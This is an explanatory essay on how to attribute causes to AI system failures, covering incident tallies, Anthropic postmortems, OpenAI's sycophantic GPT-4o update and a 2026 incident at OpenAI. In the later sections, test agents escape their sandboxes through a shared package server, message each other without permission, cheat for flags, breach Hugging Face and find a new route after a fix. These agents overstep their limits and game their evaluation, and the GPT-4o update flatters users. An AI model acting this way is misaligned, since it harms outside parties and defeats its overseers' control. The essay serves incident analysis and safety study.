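Weak diagnostic methods explain much of the poor performance in 2025. The best step score on Who&When's Magentic-One runs has since risen from 9% to 33% with the same labels. Giving models the missing inputs also helped on TraceElephant, again with the labels unchanged. A newer language model alone is not enough to improve results. Liao and colleagues' method found the labelled step in 50% of the short logs with GPT-4o and in about 40% with each of three more recent models, perhaps because they had developed it with GPT-4o.

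The labelling rule probably accounts for some of the remaining errors, but the scores don't show how many. A method that always traced failures to the earliest mistake would be marked wrong on TraceElephant whenever a checker had missed that mistake. Some of the recent improvement may also come from learning the annotators' conventions. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for assigning responsibility, such as when to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan and when to blame the agent that carried it out. Labelling the same runs under both labelling rules would show how often the choice of rule matters.

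Models' low scores at finding the faulty step are poor evidence that agent failures have interacting causes. A model can miss the only mistake in a run because the log is long, and it can find the labelled step even when the run failed only because of three mistakes together. Better evidence is that some runs succeed when replayed with the faulty step unchanged, while others still fail after that step is corrected. These results could also reflect chance or a poor correction, and the studies do not establish how common interacting mistakes are.

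## Tallies of failures in deployed AI systems

Replaying a run can show why it failed, but a company with thousands of failures also wants to know which causes account for most of them. Engineers usually find out by labeling each failure with a cause and counting the labels.

### Microsoft's generative AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used this method on the cloud services through which Microsoft sells access to models such as GPT-4. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. To analyze causes, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the root cause and left out false alarms. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number of incidents, so they give only percentages.

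Two of the researchers developed the categories as they read the incidents. They labelled the last 40% separately, and their agreement on the root cause had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They did several rounds of labelling and kept the most consistent one, so another pair of readers would probably agree less often.

| Root cause | Share of incidents | Largest subtype |
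|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Maintenance problems, such as worn-out processors (17.8%) |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings, usually through human error (13.1%) |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Missing checks on the data a model receives (6.7%) |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% | Not divided |
| Operation errors, such as expired credentials | 12.7% | Not divided |

No single kind of cause dominates the incidents, whether they are sorted into the paper's five categories or into finer groups. The three largest categories hold 73% of the incidents, compared with 60% if all five were equal. Two incidents picked at random would share a category 21.6% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from equal categories. If we use the paper's ten subtypes and the two undivided categories, the three largest groups hold 45%.

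In about half of these incidents, the service was slow or partly unavailable, and in 36% a deployment failed. The model returned invalid output in only 14.5%. If the shop's chatbot misstated a returns policy while Microsoft's service ran normally, the error would probably not appear in this tally.

### Causes and fixes

Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%, so about two-thirds or more of the bug incidents must have ended some other way. Improvised measures ended 22.4% of all incidents, 19.7% ended without intervention, and engineers ended 15.2% by restoring an earlier version of the code or settings. The rest ended through changes to settings (13.0%), repairs to infrastructure (12.1%) and action by customers or partners (10.0%).

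These figures describe how engineers stopped the disruption, which may differ from how they later repaired the system. Writing and releasing new code takes time, so an engineer on call may restore the previous version first and fix the bug later. The gap between 21.5% and 7.6% is therefore not evidence that the cause labels are wrong.

It does show that a cause label is a poor guide to the quickest remedy. In some incidents, one user's request consumed so many resources that it overloaded the service, and engineers temporarily limited how often that user could send requests. More capacity might also have prevented the overload. A successful remedy can show one condition that the failure depended on, but not what else it depended on. Some remedies don't show even one, as when moving traffic to another region ends an outage that routing didn't cause.

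### One label per incident

When an incident fitted several categories, Chen and colleagues settled disagreements by choosing the one most prominent in the incident and the engineers' discussion. The shares therefore add up to 100%, but they do not show how often causes combined. Some of the paper's examples involve combinations, such as a fixed limit that is too low for a sudden surge in traffic. This counts as a configuration issue, although the failure would not have happened without the surge.

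Suppose the shop's engineers tally 100 wrong answers, all of which needed both a stale index and a long session. The stale index is more prominent in 70 of the incident reports and the long session in the other 30, so the tally shows two separate problems, one more than twice as large as the other. But rebuilding the index would prevent all 100 failures, not just 70. If either condition alone had been enough to cause each failure, the tally could look the same, but rebuilding the index would prevent none of them.

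A different labelling rule can also change which cause seems to dominate. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. When several factors contributed to an incident, the researchers labelled it with the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. They attributed about 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 20% to infrastructure.

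This is much more concentrated than the earlier result, but the two studies differ in more than the rule. Ranganathan and colleagues used four categories and covered a narrower service in a later period. Their inference engine category also includes timeouts, slow responses and crashes, which a code bug or a shortage of capacity can cause. Chen and colleagues treated slow service as a symptom and looked for its cause.

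Dogga, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoARTS*, recorded every contributing factor they could find in 2,051 high-impact incidents across 468 services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They read the incident reports and asked the responsible engineers when something was unclear. The average incident had about 3.6 factors. A quarter had only one, and about half had four or more.

One service became unavailable after a customer sent it 60 times the load it could handle. The original report had a single label, "Service – Load Threshold". Dogga and colleagues also found that nothing limited the customer's requests, that a bug kept resources tied up after requests failed, and that no alert detected the early symptoms. The team couldn't see the service's performance data during the outage because the data were stored with the failed service. A request limit, a fix for the bug, or a monitor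 that restarted the service early could each have prevented the outage.

Problems with detection, such as missing alerts or tests, contributed to 61% of the Azure incidents, more than any other group of factors. Chen and colleagues' tally could not have produced this result because none of its five categories covers missing detection. Single labels can also be wrong. Dogga and colleagues checked the labels that engineers had given 1,241 incidents and judged 29% incorrect.

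An average of 3.6 factors doesn't mean an average interaction order of 3.6. The unreachable performance data may have prolonged the outage, but the service had already failed. Other factors may each have been enough on their own. Most of these services were also probably ordinary software, so the average may not hold for AI systems.

Some pairs of factors appeared together more often than chance would predict. Faulty code changes contributed to 25% of incidents and missing alerts to 34%. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 8.5% of incidents, but they did so in 15%. An interaction is plausible because a faulty change can do more harm when no alert reveals it. But the excess could also arise if teams that neglect alerts release more faulty code.

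### Several labels on one conversation

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign of noticing a problem. Potts and Sudhof defined eight types of these "invisible" failures, and a conversation could have more than one.

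| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The AI repeats itself despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself without acknowledging it |
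| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user corrects an error, but not completely |
| Mystery failure | None of the other types explains the failure |

Walkaways were the most common type of failure, followed by silent mismatches and confidence traps. These are all symptoms, so an engineer who learns that walkaways are common still doesn't know what to repair. A user may walk away because the model misread the question, the retriever found the wrong page, or the answer was too long.

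To find types that go together, Potts and Sudhof compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if the types were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A ratio above 1 means that two types appear together more often than they would if they occurred independently. Contradictions were strongly associated with both confidence traps and death spirals.

These associations don't by themselves show that causes interact, because some may follow from the definitions. When an AI contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, so if it sounded certain and the user didn't object, a single mistake gets the exchange labeled both "confidence trap" and "contradiction unravel".

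The association between death spirals and contradictions may come from conversation length. Both types need several turns, and 63% of the conversations in the sample had only one. Suppose each type occurs in 10% of the longer conversations, independently of the other. Each then occurs in 3.7% of all conversations, and if they were also independent across all conversations, they would coincide in 0.14%. They would in fact coincide in 0.37%, or 2.7 times as often, although neither affects the other.

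The eight types are also outcomes rather than the conditions that can interact to produce them, such as long sessions and ambiguous questions.

The sample is large, but its labels are uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, their agreement on the types was only 0.52 on the kappa scale. It rose to 0.81 when both read only a short report of signals that models had already picked out, such as "user repeats request". This higher agreement means that the two models draw similar conclusions from the same report, but both may repeat an error in it. Even with the report, agreement on contradictions was only 0.54, so the pairs that involve contradictions are less reliable.

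Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' opening messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, but the three most common types stayed the same. A stable mix of symptoms is therefore compatible with most of the failures disappearing. (The test could hardly produce death spirals or contradictions between turns, because each conversation had only one turn. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the four models it was judging.)

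### Causes inferred from public reports

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems of all kinds. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an incident, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites several critics who argue that media reports generally contain too little technical detail.

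Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to infer causes despite this. Annotators first record the system's goal, such as translation, which reports nearly always reveal. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to help judge which methods the system probably used, and infer likely technical causes from the goal and methods. They mark each label as "known" or "potential" and link it to a passage in the reports.

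In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, close to the Azure figure of 3.6. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the two lists of causes are very different. Annotators marked 51% of all labels as only "potential". If they marked every goal as known, about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were "potential".

The procedure can also create associations between causes. If annotators decide that one translation system failed because of biased data and an unusual input, the next annotator will see both labels when looking up similar incidents. The pair may then spread through the database without new evidence that the two causes occurred together. Using earlier cases is sensible for finding possible explanations, but the resulting labels are unsuitable for measuring how often causes combine.

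Companies have better information about their own systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that they could, for example, check whether instructions to the people who rated a model's answers had biased their feedback. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI committed companies to report, as far as they could, the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis. Such reports could make the cause labels more accurate, but they would not reveal failure rates because nobody knows how many AI systems are in use, as *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out.

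### Crashes of automated vehicles

Automated driving has better data, partly because the US road safety agency NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyses 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Of the 1,437 involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and 20% were in a mixed group, mostly other vehicles backing into the automated one.

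These three types account for 72% of the crashes, but the type of crash doesn't identify its cause. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, another vehicle struck the automated one. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60% of all crashes with the system engaged. A car that is hit while waiting at a red light may have done what its designers intended, so many of these crashes may not be AI failures. Others may have happened because the car stopped where a human driver would have kept going.

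Other researchers have looked for combinations of conditions. In *Association rule mining of damage severities in autonomous vehicle rear-end crashes*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 634 reports of automated-vehicle collisions in California and 2,013 rear-end crashes of human-driven vehicles at nearly the same places. They used a statistical model to identify important individual factors and a separate search to find factors that often occurred together. Roadside parking, traffic signals, intersections and two-way roads without a median appeared in most of the combinations.

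The search produces *association rules*, such as "if a crash happens near a traffic signal and roadside parking, it is likely to be a rear-end crash". A rule with two conditions can hold even if only one of them matters. Suppose 60% of crashes near signals are rear-end crashes, with or without roadside parking, compared with 30% elsewhere. The rule about signals and parking will look strong even though parking makes no difference. To test for an interaction, researchers must compare crashes with both conditions, each condition alone, and neither, as the shop's engineers did with the stale index and the long session.

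Ren and colleagues' comparison group also consists of crashes. It can show how automated vehicles' crashes differ from human drivers' crashes on the same streets, but not whether roadside parking makes a crash more likely, because the data include no trips without a crash. In *Driving with Influence*, Astle and Haus (2026) found different combinations of crash factors for two kinds of driving automation, but they describe their results as exploratory.

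Mileage data can provide some of the missing information. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines 648 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis, from June 2025 to April 2026, with estimates of how far the taxis drove. The last column below shows the number of crashes divided by the estimated distance.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
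|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

San Francisco had the most crashes and Austin the fewest, but Austin had the highest crash rate per mile. The mileage estimates assume that each city's share of the driving matched its share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025. If Austin's share was growing, its taxis drove more miles than the table shows and its true rate was lower.

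Adjusting for mileage can also change a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that automated-vehicle incidents rose slightly over time, but incidents per mile driven in California fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant.

City totals are still too coarse to show most interactions. To find out whether rain is more dangerous at night, an analyst needs the mileage for each combination of weather and time of day. Taxi operators could probably calculate this from their own logs.

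### What a better tally would record

A tally could measure how often causes combine if its compilers listed several conditions for each failure and noted the role of each. For the overloaded Azure service, they would record that the surge in requests triggered the outage, that a request limit would have prevented it, and that the unreachable performance data could only have delayed the recovery. Where possible, they would check these judgements by replaying the failure, as researchers do with agent runs.

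The compilers would also need records of success under the same conditions, though not of every success. The shop's 100,000 conversations from the earlier example included 1,960 failures. If the shop keeps all of these and a random 1 in 50 of the successes, it has about 3,900 conversations to label. About 15 of the sampled successes will have both a stale index and a long session, which implies about 750 such successes in total. Since 250 failures also had both conditions, the estimated failure rate for these conversations is 250 / 1,000, or 25%, which matches the true rate. The estimate is rough because it relies on only about 15 sampled successes, and it would fall outside the range from 21% to 31% about a third of the time. The shop could improve it by keeping more of the successes in which both conditions held.

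Finally, the compilers would need a rule for when to stop looking for causes. Microsoft's incident reports include a "five whys" exercise, in which engineers keep asking why something happened. When the chatbot gives an old policy, they might stop at the stale index and count one cause, or go on to the missed rebuild and the misleading dashboard behind it and count three.

Analysts could count a condition only if the operator could have changed it and the failure would not have happened without it, and count a chain like this one only once. Any such rule is partly arbitrary, but applying it to every incident would at least make the counts comparable. The list of categories should also stay fixed during the count. Dogga and colleagues still needed a new category about once every 20 incidents in the last quarter of their study, so later incidents may seem to have more causes simply because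 analysts had more labels to choose from.

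## Investigations of single incidents

An investigation of a single incident can establish which conditions were present, when each began, and what changed after engineers removed it, whereas a tally describes each failure in only a line or two. This detail is often enough to distinguish faults that merely overlap in time from conditions that cause failures only in combination, which look the same to users. Repairing one of several overlapping faults stops only the failures that fault causes, while removing one condition from a necessary combination stops all the failures that combination causes.

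### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models.

| Began | Fault | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long ones | Corrected routing, 4 September |
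| 25 August | A wrong setting occasionally put out-of-place text into answers, such as Thai characters in English sentences | Old setting restored, 2 September |
| 25 or 26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next word | Old code restored, 4 to 12 September |

These were three separate faults, and each needed its own fix. All three were active at the same time for about a week. Anthropic does not report whether two of them ever affected the same request or, if so, whether the answer was worse than their separate effects would suggest.

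The overlapping bugs made each other harder to find, even if they did not make each other more harmful. They caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. A user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. This looked to Anthropic's engineers like random decline with no single cause.

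Two of the bugs also depended on combinations of conditions. The routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and in the worst hour two days later the bug affected 16% of requests. Without the bug, the change would presumably have misrouted nothing. The interaction measure is then 16 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 15.2 percentage points, nearly the whole effect. Under the but-for test, all of the misrouted requests in that hour were due to the bug and 95% were also due to the traffic change, assuming that the bug alone would still have affected 0.8%. The bug was the better target for repair, because correcting the routing ended the problem, while undoing the traffic change would have left the original 0.8%.

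The compiler bug depended on more conditions. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

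The bug therefore required at least four conditions: the approximate method, the missing workaround, certain batch sizes and a vulnerable configuration. Even when all four were present, it appeared only some of the time, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A tester who started with a working system and changed one condition at a time would probably have missed it. Yet Anthropic fixed it with a single change, replacing the approximate method with an exact one that had become fast enough to use.

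### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the model reasoned less before answering unless users changed the default setting. Anthropic had chosen this to shorten delays.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
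- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its messages short.

Only the reduced reasoning and the deletion bug overlapped, for about 12 days. Anthropic added the instruction six days after fixing the deletion bug. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked from outside like one broad decline. Each was a but-for cause of its own share of the complaints. During the overlap, some users must have had a model that reasoned less and also lost its earlier reasoning, but Anthropic gives no results for this combination.

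To trigger the deletion bug, a user only had to leave a session for an hour and then return to it. Yet the faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. The bug also lay where three parts of the product met: the software that manages a session's history, the interface to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. Anthropic later had two of its models review the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. A failure with a low interaction order can thus still be hard to find for someone who examines only one component.

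Anthropic came closest to a controlled experiment when it tested the instruction to keep messages short, which limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Engineers removed lines from the model's standing instructions to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline. A team that runs many evaluations can expect one to show a drop by chance, but a drop in two models is somewhat harder to dismiss.

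Anthropic says the line harmed coding "in combination with other prompt changes". The 3% figure is not enough to show an interaction, because it measures only the harm the line does when the other changes are present. Anthropic would also need to measure the effect of adding only the line to the old instructions. It may have run this test, but it did not publish one.

### An update that flattered users

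An incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, may have happened only because several changes combined. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

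This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require the changes to affect one another. Suppose the main signal subtracts 3 points from the reward for a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 1.2. The net effect is a loss of 1.8 points with one change, a loss of 0.6 with two, and a gain of 0.6 with all three. The changes' effects on the reward add up, but training encourages flattery only when all three are present. Similarly, Alavi's classifier went wrong only when the misleading cues outweighed the bird.

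But the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the thumbs-up reward alone may have caused most of the harm. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch, so a change could have looked beneficial in separate tests while making the model considerably more sycophantic. OpenAI could have checked this by training a model with each combination of changes and measuring sycophancy in all of them, but it published no such comparison. It ended the failure by restoring the previous model, which removed every change at once, so the fix does not show which changes mattered.

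OpenAI tested the combined model, so a failure to test the parts together does not explain the incident either. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but these tests measured the wrong outcome. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

### The Hugging Face breach

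In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server was connected to the internet.

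The agents used the package server to exchange messages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

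OpenAI's own findings, published in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, include three kinds of conditions.

| | Conditions | Evidence that they mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | A team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that a run need not stop. OpenAI did not apply its monitors of agents' reasoning to these evaluations. | OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. |
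| Test set-up | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some agents could reason for far longer than in OpenAI's products, and without the products' safeguards. | Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198. In later tests, the software and instructions used in products could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. |
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, persisted with hopeless tasks, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals. | Complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during training. |

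Much of this evidence falls short of a but-for test. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation, and each was about 47 times as likely as another task to come up in the agents' messages. This very strong association fits events in May, when agents in training started misusing the package server on tasks that depended on files they could not reach. But unsolved tasks are also hard, so agents work on them for longer, and longer runs were themselves more likely to lead agents to the messages. Removing the 198 tasks would probably have prevented most of the activity, but it is not known whether it would have prevented the breach.

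The claim about monitoring also has a gap, because an alert prevents a breach only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and to agents' messages on the package server, but they let the run continue. OpenAI also tested its monitors on this incident only after improving them with knowledge of it, so the test probably overstates what the monitors would have detected in July.

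A hundredfold reduction from the products' software and instructions, applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would leave about seven. Seven agents might still have been enough, or they might have achieved nothing, because the attack depended on shared work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents together reached goals that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task so they could gather information for the rest. Evaluating one agent at a time could not have measured what the group could do.

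One condition was a mistaken belief among the agents. They had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, which should have been enough for an agent that only wanted a passing score. But they had read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions, but it agrees that this belief kept many agents going for days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. If the agents had known this, they would still have cheated, but many would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

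### A repair that did not hold

OpenAI's engineers unintentionally tested one cause before the breach. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it stopped working. The engineers took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness agents had used to take control of it. Rebuilding the server also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another weakness and another way to leave messages.

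The weakness that OpenAI closed was therefore not necessary for the breach. The one that agents used instead may not have been necessary either, since they might have found a third. The but-for test has the same problem here as in Halpern's example of the lightning and the arsonist. An investigator can avoid the problem by describing the cause more broadly, as any route from the sandboxes to the internet. Cutting off every route would very probably have protected Hugging Face.

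After engineers fixed one cause of the failure, these agents in effect looked for another way to produce it, which an ordinary bug does not do. This complicates every method that removes one condition and watches what happens. If the failure continues, the removed condition may still have caused it the last time.

Missing the signs in May may have mattered both because the package server stayed exposed and because training continued in the meantime. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model that drove most of the attack had been in training while agents could use the server for messages and internet access, and training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. Closing the route in July could not undo what the model had already learned.

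### Why the accounts name different causes

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' misconduct to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also describes unauthorised messages and internet access in May and the takeover of the package server in June, so "rare" is hard to accept except as a description of the outcome's severity. The three conditions also omit the decisions of OpenAI's staff, although the company lists its missed signals and slow escalation elsewhere.

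Other accounts treat OpenAI's decisions as the main cause. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. She regards talk of autonomous models as a convenient way for OpenAI to avoid responsibility. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the company could release its models on time.

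The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also concluded in September 2026 that the breach was chiefly a human failure, according to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). Townhall is a conservative news site that uses the article to argue against wider government powers over AI, and some details in its summary do not match the other reports. It says engineers watched a model exploit the package server and chose not to intervene. The closest event in OpenAI's report is the decision of 27 June, but that concerned an earlier weakness, which the company closed before the breach. OpenAI did not detect the July activity until 19 July. Townhall also describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, but OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues both identify two models. The *Bulletin* may not have made these errors, and they don't refute its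 conclusion, because the missed signals in May and June are well documented.

Wijk and colleagues say much more about the agents than about the staff, partly because of their terms of access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, leaving out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. The investigators took no payment and had over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but an investigation limited to that week could not have found that a decision in May was the main cause.

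The categories also overlap. People at OpenAI chose the tasks, the length of the runs, the safeguards and how to train the models. An analyst who calls all of this human failure can attribute the whole breach to it, just as Levine could attribute all breast cancer to being over 15. An analyst who asks why these agents attacked another company, when a different model under the same staff might have given up, will point to the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because the breach probably would not have happened if either the staff had stopped the run in June or the agents had stopped at an impossible task. The but-for test does not rank such conditions, so people rank them by who had a duty to act or what would be easiest to change, and they can disagree about that even when they agree on what happened.

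### A fatal crash in Tempe

Official accident investigators have long had to rank causes. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

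Better software, working emergency brakes or an attentive operator could each have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, and weak oversight by the state. The full list supports changing the company's safety practices, which a reader who saw only the probable cause could miss by attributing the death to one person's inattention. A company that relies on one person to watch an automated car for hours should expect that person's attention to lapse.

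### Is there ever a root cause?

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that investigators should not attribute an accident to one root cause, a practice he calls "fundamentally wrong". In his view, hazardous systems such as hospitals and power stations have so many layers of defence that a single failure seldom causes a catastrophe. Several small failures must occur together, each necessary but not sufficient. Cook thinks people name a root cause because they need something specific to blame. Leveson's theory of accidents in which no component fails also emphasises the system over its parts.

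Cook's description fits the Tempe crash and the compiler bug well. He shows that several conditions have an equal claim to be called the cause, but if each was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. A failure with several causes may therefore need only one repair. Anthropic, for example, ended a failure that had at least four conditions by replacing one method of calculation.

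Investigators can also find several causes in any incident if they look for long enough. Any failure that reaches users got past the existing checks, so an investigator can always count the failure to catch it as a second cause. Claude's routing bug would then have two causes, the bug itself and an evaluation that didn't detect it. Every incident would have more than one cause under this rule, so finding several in AI incidents would show nothing about AI. It would be more informative to separate the conditions that produced the bad answers from those that only allowed them to continue. Counted that way, the original 0.8% of misrouted requests were caused by one fault.

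The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic says in its 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share so much technical detail, but that the "scope and complexity" of the bugs justified it. Faults that an engineer finds and fixes in an afternoon rarely get a public report. Cook was also writing about atypical failures, namely catastrophes in heavily defended systems.

Cook's more practical objection is that repairing the causes of the last accident does little to prevent the next one. The flaws in a complex system keep changing, so the same combination is unlikely to recur, and the repair may add new complications. *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations*, a blog post that defends his view, contrasts it with a guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The guide accepts that accidents have many causes, but it tells investigators to trace them back to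 root causes, usually failures of management or planning, because similar accidents will otherwise happen again. The blog post argues that the next incident will probably involve a different combination of hidden faults. It recommends studying what people do to keep a flawed system working, so that they can do more of it.

Anthropic's two incidents provide evidence for both views. The six causes were all different, and repairing the three from 2025 could not have prevented the three from 2026. The compiler bug also supports Cook's warning about repairs, because it appeared when engineers tried to fix something else. But in both incidents Anthropic's evaluations initially missed the decline, and its staff had trouble distinguishing real complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Investigators following the British guide would look for this kind of recurring weakness. Anthropic found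 it in 2025 and promised more sensitive evaluations, but the problem returned within six months, so identifying a root cause was not enough to remove it.

The Hugging Face breach fits less well with the idea that the next incident will be different. Agents given impossible tasks misused the same package server in May, June and July. The weaknesses they exploited changed, but the pattern was stable enough that a thorough investigation in May might have prevented the breach.

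The July incident at OpenAI also counts against the view that one repair usually ends a failure, because the agents found a substitute for what the engineers had removed. The view is reasonable for the routing bug, and it holds in a weaker sense for the flattering update, where the repair was to withdraw the whole update. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an agent's misbehaviour. To answer this, investigators would have to rerun the tasks in a properly sealed environment, first with each countermeasure alone and then with several together, and give the agents enough time to look for a way around them.
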